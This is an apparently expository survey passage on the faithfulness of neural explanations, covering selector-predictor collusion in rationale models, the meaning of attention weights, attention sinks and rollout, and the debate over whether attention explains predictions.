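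Liu and colleagues supported their argument with an experiment on reviews of a beer's smell. They trained a selector to keep about 10% of the words but didn't reward it for accurate predictions, so its choices were in effect random. A predictor trained on these fragments reached about 95% accuracy on the training reviews. When they gave the same fragments to a predictor trained on full reviews, it scored only about 58%. They concluded that the fragments contained very little sentiment and that the first predictor had learned meaningless patterns.

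The experiment shows that high training accuracy is no evidence of a meaningful rationale, but it is weak evidence that the selector created the correlation. The full-text predictor had never trained on fragments, so 58% may understate how much sentiment they contained. In a similar test on the look of beers, Yu, Chang and colleagues trained a predictor on random selections of 10% of the words, and it was 65.7% accurate. A selector that ignores the label cannot give the predictor a code for it that works on new reviews. Liu and colleagues' first predictor also did poorly on reviews outside the training set, which suggests that it had memorised individual fragments.

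### One pixel for ten digits

Collusion can also be the optimal solution for the two networks. In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) studied selectors and predictors trained together with a penalty on the number of selected features. They proved that if the input fully determines the label and there are at least as many features as classes, the optimum is to select at most one feature per input, with the choice of feature identifying the class.

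They demonstrated this by training L2X on MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. Each image has 784 pixels and there are only ten digits, so a selector can reserve different pixels for each digit. Limited to one pixel per image, L2X was 96.0% accurate, compared with 97.8% for a network that read whole images.

To expose the code, they trained another predictor, EVAL-X, on images in which each pixel had a 50% chance of being hidden. These random masks were unrelated to the digit, so EVAL-X had no code to learn. Given the pixels that L2X had selected, it was 11.4% accurate, about the same as guessing. The test is a little harsh, since EVAL-X's training images almost never had just one visible pixel. But the brightness of one pixel could not distinguish ten digits 96% of the time, so L2X's choice of pixel must have conveyed the digit.

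Holvoet (2025), in *Investigating Unfaithful Behavior in Neural Rationale Models*, turns this kind of comparison into a measure:

degree of unfaithfulness = accuracy of the model's own predictor − accuracy of an independently trained predictor on the same rationales

For L2X on the digits, this difference is 84.6 percentage points. The independent predictor can be an ordinary full-text model, but then part of the difference may arise because the model wasn't trained on fragments, as in Liu and colleagues' experiment.

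Joint training can also hide a feature that determines which other features matter. Jethani and colleagues give the example of troponin, a blood marker of heart damage, in patients with chest pain. A heart scan may best predict the risk of death if the troponin level is abnormal, and a chest X-ray if it is normal. A selector can use the level to choose which image to pass on, but leave out the level itself. The type of image then indicates which rule the predictor should apply. In three artificial datasets where one number always determined the rule, L2X selected that number in only 24% to 62% of cases.

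Their remedy, REAL-X, trains its predictor on random masks, as with EVAL-X, and the selector must find features that work for that predictor. REAL-X selected the deciding number every time. On the handwritten digits, REAL-X was 93.8% accurate, and EVAL-X was 86.7% accurate from the same pixels. Two radiologists ranked the selections of four methods on 50 chest X-rays, giving REAL-X an average rank of 1.08 and L2X 3.57.

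The EVAL-X test favours REAL-X because the two predictors are trained in the same way, and the radiologists' rankings measure plausibility. Still, a predictor trained only on random masks cannot learn a selector's code, which is stronger protection than any test score. This training does not rule out a dominant selector. Almost any predictor would associate "disappointed" with a negative review, so a REAL-X selector could still select that word because of "Iran".

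### Checking the unselected words

Yu, Chang and colleagues looked for collusion in the text that the selector leaves out. They added a third network, the complement predictor, which tries to predict the label from the unselected words. The selector learns to help the main predictor and hinder this one, with a penalty added to its cost:

penalty = max(predictor's loss − complement predictor's loss + h, 0)

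The penalty disappears only when the complement predictor's loss is higher than the rationale predictor's by at least the margin h. In the full stop scheme, the sentiment stays in the unselected text, so both networks predict well and the penalty is close to h. The selector can reduce the penalty by moving the words that express sentiment into the rationale.

This helped most where collusion had been worst. For the selector that received a label in advance, accuracy when predicting from the unselected words fell from 85.8% to 73.6%, while accuracy from the rationale fell only from 87.0% to 85.3%. On reviews covering several aspects, the share of selected words that matched human annotations rose from 68.4% to 85.7%. But the rationales remained incomplete, because 73.6% is still far above the 50% expected from text with no sentiment.

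A rationale can include all the relevant words and still encode the answer in another way. *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* (Zheng, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes a model in which an ordinary classifier first reads the whole text. The selector then passes on the first word if the answer is positive and the first two words if it is negative. Adding all the sentiment words to this rationale would leave nothing useful for the complement predictor. The main predictor could still get the answer by counting the opening words, and the rationale would look far more reasonable.

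### Making codes useless to the predictor

Liu and colleagues' remedy starts by training a second selector, the attacker, to find words in each review that make the predictor give the wrong label. If the predictor treats a full stop as a sign of a positive review, the attacker can succeed by selecting one from any negative review, but if the predictor relies on genuine praise, the attacker will often find none to select. The attacker succeeded very often against the standard model on all three beer datasets. This is better evidence that the model relies on meaningless patterns than the experiment with random fragments.

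They then train the predictor to answer 50/50 whenever it receives the attacker's selection. Selecting a full stop no longer earns the selector any reward, so it has to learn to select something else. After this training, the attacker succeeded only about half the time. This result shows that the training worked as intended, but it isn't an independent test, because the predictor was trained to answer 50/50 on the attacker's selections.

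The attacker may also find real praise in a negative review with mixed opinions, and the predictor then learns to treat praise as neutral. Liu and colleagues calculated how far this could go. If such praise occurs in a share p of positive reviews and a share q of negative ones, the predictor's confidence that it means "positive" settles at

1 − q / (2p + 2q)

With p = 0.9 and q = 0.3, the confidence is 0.875. It cannot fall below 0.75 as long as praise is at least as common in positive reviews as in negative ones.

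The attacker raised F1 overlap with human annotations by 0.9 to 9.0 points in all nine beer settings tested. Each result came from a single random starting point, although Jain and colleagues had already shown how much such models vary between starting points. In *Breaking Free from MMI*, Liu and colleagues averaged results over five starting points, and the attacker's advantage over the standard model shrank to between 0.3 and 1.8 points on two beer and two hotel datasets. The attacker therefore seems to improve rationale quality only slightly.

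Another approach, FR, has the selector and the predictor share one encoder, so the encoder the predictor uses also has to process full texts. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, with about 20% of the words selected, FR raised F1 for smell from 49.8 to 69.4 but lowered it for palate from 58.8 to 51.7. Adding the attacker to FR brought further gains, which suggests sharing an encoder had not removed every meaningless pattern.

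Separate training stops FRESH's selector from adapting to the predictor, but the final predictor still learns from the selector's output. That output comes from a classifier that has read the whole text, so it may contain traces of the classifier's decision, which the final predictor can learn to use. This may be why FRESH's masks were somewhat informative in Jacovi and Goldberg's test. REAL-X prevents this because its predictor never trains on the selector's choices.

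*Breaking Free from MMI* trains the selector by rewarding it for a large response in the predictor's encoder rather than for accurate predictions. The size of the response is the length of the encoder's output vector, so (3, 4) scores 5 and (0.3, 0.4) scores 0.5. Trained networks tend to respond strongly to features they have learned to use and weakly to unfamiliar ones. Training the selector this way raised F1 by 1.8 to 6.2 points over the standard model on the same four datasets.

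The new signal removes the selector's direct reward for encoding the label. But the predictor still learns labels from whatever the selector passes on, and if it has learned to use full stops, they may also produce a large response. The most successful version also restored the reward for accurate predictions, and with it the original incentive to collude. F1 scores cannot show whether the selector still encoded the label, because they measure only how well the selected words match human highlights.

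### The selector is still a black box

Zheng and colleagues doubt that repairs of this kind go far enough. They describe a selector that first decides on a sentiment and then passes on the three words that express it most strongly. The rationale would look excellent, but nobody could inspect the process that made the decision. A single network could learn to imitate both steps, and from the outside it would look like an ordinary selector. Researchers already accept that the predictor is a black box, so Zheng and colleagues ask what part of the model is interpretable if the selector is one too.

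They tested how well people can understand real selectors by making small changes to film review sentences, such as replacing "story" with "narrative", and counting only changes that left the prediction the same. The rationale changed in 33.5% of cases for HardKuma and 22.6% for a model trained with REINFORCE. With HardKuma, more than 70% of the changes in selection affected words other than the one replaced, often five or more words away.

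Graduate students who knew machine learning then saw ten examples of a model's selections and tried to match rationales to the original and altered sentences. They got 45 of 80 right, about as many as expected from guessing.

A selector can be unstable without using a code, because a sentence may contain several phrases that support the prediction equally well, and a small change could make the selector switch between them. The user study was also small. But a code would be very hard to notice in selections that shift for no apparent reason, and readers who cannot predict what a selector will choose have little reason to trust that its selection shows the real basis for the prediction.

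### Deciding first and selecting afterwards

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that a model meant to select and then predict may really predict, select and predict again, with the first prediction hidden. Their alternative, predict-select-verify, makes the first prediction openly:

1. The predictor classifies the full text.
2. A selector looks for words that support this decision.
3. The predictor runs again on those words alone, and the rationale passes only if the decision is the same.

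The predictor has already made the decision, so the selector cannot influence it, and the model loses no accuracy by hiding text. But the exclusion guarantee is lost, because the rationale shows only that the selected words are enough for the decision, not that the decision came from them. Many selections may meet that test, including unhelpful ones such as "nice" from the book holder review.

To find more informative words, Jacovi and Goldberg ask why the model predicted one class rather than another. The user picks text that seems to support the rejected class, and the method searches for the smallest addition that restores the model's actual prediction. They tried an automatic version on a news story about a fault in Siemens phones that might hurt the company's profits. The correct category was business, but the model had predicted science and technology. Without the headline, the model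 predicted business. Adding back any one of "Siemens", "Cell" or "Users" from the headline changed the prediction to science and technology. This gives a developer a specific error to investigate, and anyone with access to the model can repeat the test.

Zheng and colleagues object that the verification step uses text with missing words, which may be unlike anything in the predictor's training data and could produce arbitrary answers. Jacovi and Goldberg partly anticipated this problem. They used BERT, which is pretrained to fill in hidden words, and included randomly masked texts when training it to classify. This makes the predictor's answers on fragments more trustworthy, but it cannot show that the predictor processes a fragment the same way as the full text. Its original decision may still have depended on "Iran" even if "disappointed" passes the test.

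## What an attention weight measures

Unlike a rationale extractor, an attention layer doesn't withhold any words from the predictor. Its weights are exactly those used to average the hidden states, which is one step in the calculation. How much we can learn about a word from its weight depends on the steps before and after.

### From scores to an average

The weights start as scores, one for each hidden state. In the additive attention of Bahdanau and colleagues, a small network computes the score from the hidden state h and a query q:

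scoreᵢ = v · tanh(W₁hᵢ + W₂q)

Training sets the vector v and the matrices W₁ and W₂, and tanh squeezes each number into the range from −1 to 1. The query represents what the network is working on. In translation, it is the network's state just before it produces the next word. A classifier with a single input text has no such state, so its query is a fixed set of trained numbers or is missing altogether, as Bastings and Filippova (2020) explain in *The elephant in the interpretability room*. A function called softmax then produces the weights:

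weightᵢ = exp(scoreᵢ) / sum of exp(score) over all positions

output = sum of weightᵢ × hᵢ

For the five tokens of "golden colour, stale smell", scores of 2.3, 1.6, 0, 0.9 and 0.5 give weights of 0.50, 0.25, 0.05, 0.12 and 0.08. The weights are relative, so if the review lacked "colour" and the other scores stayed the same, the weight on "golden" would rise to 0.66.

Transformers use the scaled dot-product attention of Vaswani and colleagues. The layer multiplies each hidden state by three trained matrices to get a query, a key and a value. One position's score for another is

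score = (query · key) / √d

where d is the number of entries in a key. Dividing by √d keeps the scores from growing with the length of the vectors. After the softmax, the layer averages the values rather than the hidden states themselves. Each layer runs several of these calculations side by side, known as heads, and a further matrix combines their outputs.

### Weight, contribution and effect

The weight on a hidden state, that state's contribution to the average, and the effect of the original word on the prediction are three different quantities that are easy to confuse. Suppose a layer gives a weight of 0.8 to a vector of length 0.1 and a weight of 0.2 to a vector of length 2.0. The contributions have lengths 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 and 0.2 × 2.0 = 0.40, so the second vector contributes five times as much with a quarter of the weight.

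In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) showed that a large attention weight in BERT can have little effect because it multiplies a short vector. They multiplied each weight by the length of its vector, measured after the value and output matrices have transformed it. Earlier researchers had been puzzled that BERT gives very large weights to the token that separates two passages, although changing those weights barely affects its predictions. Kobayashi and colleagues found a rank correlation of −0.69 between the weight on this token and the length of its vector, so the large weights mostly multiply short vectors. They also found that common words have shorter vectors than rare ones, while the weights show almost no relation to word frequency, so BERT reduces the contribution of common words in a way that an attention map doesn't show.

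Length still leaves out direction. A long vector can push the prediction towards "high", towards "low" or towards neither, and two long vectors can cancel out. For a classifier with one attention layer followed by a linear output layer, Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, give an exact breakdown that includes direction:

logit = sum of weightᵢ × (the logit that hidden state i would produce alone)

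If the state at "golden" would produce a logit of 2 on its own, an attention weight of 0.50 makes its contribution 1. If the state at "stale" would produce −3, a weight of 0.12 makes its contribution −0.36.

Even these contributions come from hidden states, not words. Removing "stale" from the review would change the hidden states around it, and therefore the scores and all the weights. The attention weight on "stale" doesn't measure any of these changes. Bastings and Filippova point out that attention describes only one point in the computation.

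### When the hidden states are nearly alike

A recurrent encoder can mix information from different words so thoroughly that its hidden states become similar. *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* (Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues, 2020) measured this similarity on 12 datasets using conicity, the average cosine similarity between each hidden state and the mean of all the hidden states. Conicity equals 1 when they all point the same way. The encoders scored between 0.43 and 0.77, while vectors with random directions scored between 0.02 and 0.30.

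A weighted average of nearly identical vectors is nearly the same whatever the weights are. In Tutek and Šnajder's formula, if each of the five hidden states would produce a logit of 2 alone, any set of weights gives a logit of 2. A map with 90% of the weight on the comma and a map with 90% on "golden" would then lead to the same prediction, and neither would identify the word that mattered. Real classifiers can come close to this. On news articles, Tutek and Šnajder found that a single hidden state gave the predicted class a probability of 0.89 on average.

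Mixing may also explain some strange attention maps. In Yelp reviews, punctuation made up 11.0% of the tokens but received 28.6% of the attention. Mohankumar and colleagues suspect that the hidden states at punctuation marks summarise the surrounding text. If so, a high weight on a full stop may be accurate for its hidden state but mislead readers who think it refers to the full stop itself.

### Encoders that keep words apart

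Mohankumar and colleagues modified the encoder, an LSTM (a common type of recurrent network). Their Orthogonal LSTM removes from each new hidden state the component along the mean of the earlier ones. Their Diversity LSTM keeps the usual architecture but adds conicity to the training loss, so training favours hidden states that differ. The table compares their accuracy, in per cent, with that of an ordinary LSTM and of a network that processes each word without context before attention.

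| Task | Ordinary LSTM | Diversity LSTM | Orthogonal LSTM | No context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film review sentences | 81.79 | 79.95 | 80.05 | 80.05 |
| Yelp reviews | 95.60 | 95.40 | 96.00 | 92.85 |
| Diabetes diagnosis from patient records | 92.31 | 91.99 | 87.05 | 85.39 |
| Questions on news articles | 63.07 | 58.19 | 54.30 | 37.40 |
| Questions that need two facts | 40.10 | 40.20 | 56.10 | 33.20 |

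The drop in performance was usually small, but it reached 5 to 9 points on the news questions. On film review sentences, the redesigned encoders did no better than the network without context, so they may have gained clarity only by giving up what a recurrent encoder adds. On the news questions, they kept most of that advantage.

The Diversity LSTM gave punctuation 3.1% of the attention on Yelp instead of 28.6%, and shuffling its attention weights changed its predictions much more. Human judges preferred its attention maps in 62% to 99% of cases, depending on the dataset, though their preferences measure plausibility.

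Hidden states can differ from one another without each representing its own word. The state at "colour" could differ from all the others and still mostly describe "golden". Tutek and Šnajder therefore tried to strengthen the link between each word and its hidden state. One of their methods, tying, penalises the distance between each hidden state and the embedding of its word. Another also trains the encoder to predict masked words from their context. With additive attention, tying changed F1 by between −1.2 and +0.5 points across five datasets.

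Tutek and Šnajder tested whether the weights now mattered by replacing them with equal weights. On full film reviews, this lowered F1 by 10.0 points for the ordinary model and 56.2 for the tied model. The tied model clearly depends on its weights, but this doesn't prove that the highest weights fall on the words responsible for the prediction, and they call their method "by no means" foolproof. In a preliminary test with three recurrent layers instead of one, the tied model's F1 fell by only 7.6 points.

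Tutek and Šnajder wanted predictions to change when the attention weights change, because this leaves fewer alternative attention maps for the same prediction. Kitada (2023), in *Improving Prediction Performance and Model Interpretability through Attention Mechanisms*, sought nearly the opposite, disturbing the attention scores during training so that the model would learn to withstand such disturbances, and reports cleaner maps and better predictions. Neither robustness nor fragility directly measures faithfulness.

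### Many maps in a transformer

In these recurrent classifiers, attention is one extra layer with one map. In a transformer, every layer has attention, and it is the only mechanism that moves information between positions. The standard version of BERT has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so it produces 144 maps for a single text, each with a row of weights for every position, and no single map represents the model's attention as a whole. Each layer also adds its input to its output through a residual connection, so information about a word can reach later layers at its own position without showing up in any attention weight.

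Some recent language models don't produce attention maps for every layer. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Salam and Uddin, 2026) describes Kimi K3, in which 69 of 93 layers use linear attention. These layers compress the preceding text into a fixed-size memory that they update token by token, so they have no softmax weights to display. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) presents another model, with three such layers for every layer of full attention. An explanation based on softmax weights covers only about a quarter of the layers in these models, and the hidden states in those layers already contain information that the linear layers have mixed in from earlier tokens.

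### Weight on the first token

In attention maps, much of the weight often falls on the first token, which usually just marks the beginning of the text. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023) introduced the term "attention sink" for this. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025), Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues found that Meta's Llama 405B put almost 80% of its attention there in a typical prompt.

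Softmax weights must sum to one, so a head cannot give zero weight to everything when the text contains nothing relevant to it. The first token is a convenient place to put the unneeded weight. In models that generate text, each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) notes that every later position can therefore attend to the first token, while attention never changes the first token's hidden state.

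Barbero and colleagues examined one head in Google's Gemma 7B that responds when the previous token is an apostrophe. Otherwise it puts its weight on the first token, which has the smallest value vector. As with BERT's separator, a large weight multiplies a short vector, so the head adds almost nothing to the hidden state. The high weight on the first token may still help keep the representations of different words distinct. When the researchers removed that token, the effect of changing "greatest" to "best" spread much further through the hidden states.

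The amount of weight on the first token depends on the model's design. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) added a gate that multiplies each head's output by numbers between 0 and 1, calculated from the current hidden state, so a head can output almost nothing whatever its attention weights are. The average share of attention on the first token fell from 46.7% to 4.8%, and performance on benchmarks improved slightly. Comparing raw attention between models with and without such gates would therefore be misleading. A nearly closed gate is also another reason why a word with a high weight may contribute little to the head's output.

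Rizwan and colleagues could not reproduce the gate's effect in models with about one million parameters, but they removed almost all of the sink by changing only the training objective. Results from such small models are little guide to the size of the effect in other models, but they show that architecture alone doesn't determine the sink.

Articles, prepositions and punctuation pose a similar problem. In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) raised the attention scores of these tokens in several small language models. The weight on them increased by 16% to 24%, but predictions hardly changed in GPT-2 and the smallest Llama model, and a larger one showed signs of harm. They confirmed the increase only for nearby tokens, so the result is weaker for longer distances. The result fits the earlier finding that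 common words in BERT have short vectors.

### Tracing weights back to the input

Several methods try to combine a transformer's many attention maps into one score per input token. The norm-weighted attention of Kobayashi and colleagues corrects for vector length, but it works within a single layer and scores only that layer's inputs. GlobEnc extends it to account for residual connections and the rescaling of hidden states between steps. *FrugalPrompt* (2025) uses GlobEnc to decide which words to cut from prompts.

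Attention rollout instead follows the weights down through the layers. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, average the heads in each layer and assume that half of each hidden state comes from attention and half from the residual connection:

adjusted weights = 0.5 × average attention + 0.5 × identity

The identity matrix gives each position a weight of 1 on itself. Multiplying the adjusted matrices of all layers then yields the rollout. Take two tokens and two layers, with these invented weights:

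| Position | Layer 1: on "golden" | Layer 1: on "colour" | Layer 2: on "golden" | Layer 2: on "colour" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| golden | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| colour | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

In layer 2, the position of "colour" seems to draw mostly on itself, but its hidden state already came largely from "golden" in layer 1. The adjusted layer 1 weights on "golden" are 0.95 from its own position and 0.40 from "colour". In layer 2, the adjusted weights of "colour" are 0.1 on "golden" and 0.9 on itself. Rollout therefore gives "golden" a share of 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.40 = 0.455, more than twice its raw layer 2 weight of 0.2. Without the residual connections, the share would be 0.82. The result depends heavily on the assumption of an even split between attention and the residual connection, which nobody has measured in this model.

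Abnar and Zuidema also proposed attention flow, which treats the weights as the capacities of pipes and calculates how much could flow from each word to the output. They tested all three measures on a six-layer transformer that predicted whether a missing verb should be singular or plural, and on a compressed version of BERT trained to classify sentiment. The table gives rank correlations for the final layer.

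| Measure | Verb task: effect of blanking out words | Verb task: input gradients | Sentiment: input gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.09 |
| Rollout | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.13 |
| Flow | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.14 |

Rollout was a clear improvement on the verb task, where the subject largely determines the answer. On sentiment, all three measures were almost unrelated to the gradients. This comparison cannot show whether the attention measures or the gradients were wrong, since gradients also have faults.

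Rollout treats the weights as proportions of information, so it ignores vector length and direction. Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*, list other omissions, including the feed-forward networks that process each position between attention layers. They call rollout a diagnostic of how attention spreads information rather than a faithful attribution. They also show that repeated averaging can make the rows of the rollout matrix converge. In the example, the two positions' shares from "golden" differ by 0.55 after one layer and by 0.36 after two. If this continues through many layers, every position appears to draw on the same words in the same proportions, partly because of how the method multiplies its matrices.

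Rollout also does not depend on the class being explained. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) notes that rollout scores are the same whichever class has the highest logit. In the beer review, rollout would highlight the same words as reasons for "high" and for "low".

In models that generate text, early tokens are visible to more positions, so Abnar and Zuidema warned that rollout would favour them unless researchers corrected for this. Attention sinks make the bias worse. In *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026), which proposes a rival method, rollout scored between −0.39 and −0.52 on a test of whether attributions match the sentence an answer depends on. Newer methods include more of the computation. According to the overview in *Tracing the Evidence* (2026), ALTI builds its scores from the whole attention block, including the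 residual connection, and AttnLRP passes relevance back through the transformer from the output.

### Learning which heads to use

Averaging treats all heads as equally informative, which they are not. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, give the example of a language model that reports a footballer's shortest field goal as 21 yards. One head puts high weight on the distances of the player's three field goals, while others favour seemingly unrelated words. Their method, AT2, learns one coefficient for each head:

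score of a passage = sum over heads of (coefficient × attention from the answer to the passage)

The method finds the coefficients by randomly hiding about half of the tokens in a text and measuring how the probability of the model's original answer changes. It repeats this 32 times for each of 2,000 examples. Training then adjusts the coefficients so that the scores predict these changes. This takes about as much compute as running the model 64,000 times, but the same coefficients then work for new texts.

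AT2 consistently predicted the effect of removing text better than averaged attention or a simple gradient method did. It performed about as well as methods that run many removals for every new answer, even on a model where averaged attention did badly. Scoring a new answer took less than half the time of a single run of the model. Attention weights therefore contain useful information about which passages matter, but AT2 relies on removal experiments to learn how to extract it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues judged AT2 by how well it predicted the effects of removals, the task they trained it for, so the results don't show that it identifies how the model used a passage.

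*Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) extends the idea by predicting which regions of an image influence each part of a model's written reasoning. A model with 32 layers and 36 heads per layer supplies 1,152 attention values for each region. Developers would most want these predictions when the model makes a mistake, but the training examples include only correct answers, so the predictions may be less reliable in those cases.

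*Tokengeist* (2026) applies AT2 to long conversations in which a model works as an agent. The text just before an answer may depend on a much earlier message, which a single round of attribution can miss. *Tokengeist* therefore repeats the attribution on the influential text, tracing it back step by step. On one benchmark of agent conversations, this raised the share of true sources found from around 20% to between 80% and 90%.

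## Whether attention weights explain a prediction

The dispute began with recurrent classifiers, in which a single attention layer gives each word one weight. Jain and Wallace show a negative film review in which the weights seem to single out "waste" as the reason for the verdict. They then put different weights that emphasized "was" into the same trained model, and the prediction stayed the same. The two words cannot both be the main reason, so a reader who trusts the first set of weights needs a reason to reject the second.

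### Do the weights agree with other measures?

Jain and Wallace assume that if attention weights show which words were responsible for a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of importance. They also assume that different weights should produce a different prediction, because otherwise those weights would explain the original prediction equally well.

They tested both premises on networks with a bidirectional LSTM encoder, an attention layer and an output layer. Seven tasks were two-way classifications of texts such as film reviews, news and hospital notes. Four involved answering questions about a passage, and one was inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither). For comparison, they trained an encoder that processes each word separately, so no hidden state contains information about other words.

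They ranked the words of each text by attention weight, by gradient, and by how much the output changed when the word was deleted (leave-one-out). Kendall's rank correlation between two rankings is the share of word pairs they put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A correlation of 0.37 therefore means that the rankings agree on about 68% of pairs, and 0.65 means about 82%, compared with 50% by chance.

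| Task | Attention and gradients, LSTM | Attention and gradients, no mixing | Attention and leave-one-out, LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 0.37 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Baseball or hockey posts | 0.08 | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| Type of anaemia | 0.42 | 0.81 | 0.42 |
| Questions on news articles | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| Questions that need two facts | 0.17 | 0.84 | 0.11 |
| Inference | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.44 |

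Where a task has several classes, the table gives one of them, and the others were within 0.1 of these figures.

The correlations in the middle column are high partly because Jain and Wallace held the attention weights fixed when they computed the gradients. Without mixing, a word can then affect the output only through its own hidden state, so its gradient is its attention weight multiplied by another factor. In an LSTM, the word also affects the output through the hidden states at other positions. The contrast is good evidence that mixing weakens the link between weights and words, as Jain and Wallace suspect, but weaker evidence that attention identifies the right words when there is no mixing.

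A low correlation could also mean that the gradients are wrong. Jain and Wallace don't treat gradients or leave-one-out scores as the truth, but they point out that the two generally agreed with each other much better than attention agreed with either, except on inference. They also considered whether long texts lower the correlation because they contain many irrelevant words whose ranking is arbitrary, but that noise should have lowered the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out as well. All the measures may still agree on the few most important words, which a correlation over the whole text would hide.

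### Different weights, same prediction

To test the second premise, Jain and Wallace shuffled each text's attention weights 100 times while keeping the hidden states fixed. The output often barely changed, even in texts where one word had originally received a large weight. In the "waste" review, the median change was 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1.

They then searched for the weights that differed most from the original ones while changing the prediction by at most 0.01 in classification and 0.05 in question answering. They measured the difference on a scale from 0, for identical weights, to 0.69, for weights on entirely different words. For many texts, the search found weights with a difference close to 0.69.

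Hospital notes that the model had classified as showing diabetes were an exception. A few words indicate the disease almost perfectly, and moving attention weight away from them changed the prediction. Tutek and Šnajder later found a stronger dependence on this task, where every change they made to the weights reduced the F1 score to zero.

Jain and Wallace acknowledge two weaknesses in the search. It may find weights that the model's own attention layer would be very unlikely to produce. A text may also contain several good reasons for one prediction, so two different attention maps could both be right. Jain and Wallace would want a model to highlight all the reasons, but accept that others may be satisfied with one sufficient reason.

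### The reply and its four tests

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing but criticized the replacement of attention weights. They argue that attention weights are computed by parameters trained together with the rest of the network, so replacing the weights by hand removes the link that made them a candidate explanation. Jain and Wallace had found alternative weights but not a model that would produce them.

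Wiegreffe and Pinter also argue that an explanation need not be the only one. They say the layer could have reached the same prediction in other ways, but it still computed the weights it did. They add that the search for alternative weights was too easy. An average IMDB review has 179 words, so there are 179 weights to adjust and only one output to preserve, and the search starts over for each review.

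They proposed four tests and ran them on classification tasks from the original study. The simplest was to train the network again with equal weights on all positions, to see whether the task needs attention at all. The scores are F1 for the positive class:

| Task | Learned attention | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 |
| Anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 0.902 | 0.879 |
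| Film review sentences | 0.831 | 0.822 |
| Baseball or hockey posts | 0.942 | 0.934 |
| AG News | 0.964 | 0.960 |

Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that the last two tasks cannot settle the question, because "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". This goes a little too far, since a network trained with equal weights can learn to compensate for them. The test shows whether the task requires attention, but a network trained with attention may still rely on it. When Tutek and Šnajder put equal weights into already trained networks, F1 on the baseball and hockey posts fell by 9.8 points. Retraining with equal weights had lowered it by only 0.8 points.

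Wiegreffe and Pinter also measured how much attention weights vary when nobody is trying to change them, by training eight networks from different random starting points. The weights were surprisingly stable on film review sentences but varied a lot on notes from patients without diabetes, so it is less remarkable that Jain and Wallace found very different weights for those notes. When weights vary this much between networks, one network's attention map is a poor guide to how another makes its predictions, though each map could still be faithful to its own network.

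The most demanding test was to train an adversary, a complete network that imitates the original's predictions while using different attention weights. Its training cost was

cost = difference in predictions − λ × difference in attention weights

where a larger λ puts more emphasis on changing the weights. Because the adversary computes its own weights for every text, it answers the objection that no model would produce them.

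On IMDB, one adversary reached an average difference of 0.615 out of 0.69, and its F1 of 0.905 was as good as the original's. On diabetes, an adversary could reach 0.409 without losing accuracy, but at 0.646 its F1 had dropped to 0.690. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that these results support the claim that attention is easy to manipulate, but they show that searching separately for each text had exaggerated how easy it is. Tutek and Šnajder are more cautious about the method because an adversary that copies the original's predictions also copies its mistakes, which may push it towards the same patterns in the data. They add that researchers cannot tell a misleading map from a legitimate alternative unless they know which words are relevant.

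Wiegreffe and Pinter's remaining test asked whether the weights are useful outside the network that produced them. They took a simple network that processes every word without its context, and imposed attention weights on it from different sources:

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Film review sentences | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
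| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simple network did better with the LSTM's attention weights than with weights it learned itself. On film review sentences, it did much worse with the adversary's weights than with equal weights, although the adversary itself classified those sentences well. Anaemia was the exception, where the simple network scored 0.932 with the adversary's weights and 0.931 with the original LSTM's. Wiegreffe and Pinter attribute this to the few telltale words in the notes and to the adversary's weights having stayed closer to the original's.

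This test is good evidence that ordinary training produces weights that are far from arbitrary. But the simple network benefits whenever the weights fall on words that are informative on their own, whether or not the LSTM used them. An adversary might store the information from "brilliant" in the hidden state at "and" and put its weight there. The weight would correctly describe what the adversary did but be useless to a network that receives only the word "and". The test therefore measures whether attention finds words relevant to the task, not whether it finds the words a particular model relied on.

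### Erasing what attention selects

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) held attention to an easier standard. They ignored the gap between words and hidden states and tested only whether the weights rank the hidden states correctly. To erase a hidden state, they set its weight to zero, rescaled the others to sum to one, and reran the output layer. For example, if the five tokens in "golden colour, stale smell", including the comma, have weights of 0.50, 0.25, 0.05, 0.12 and 0.08, erasing the hidden state for "golden" changes the remaining weights to 0.50, 0.10, 0.24 and 0.16.

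"Is Attention Interpretable?" tested networks on reviews with five or ten possible ratings and questions on ten topics. Some of the networks apply attention to words and then to sentences, and the tests altered only the final attention layer. Erasing the sentence with the highest weight nearly always changed the output more than erasing a random one. When it didn't, the two sentences' weights were usually close. So the weights contain some information about importance.

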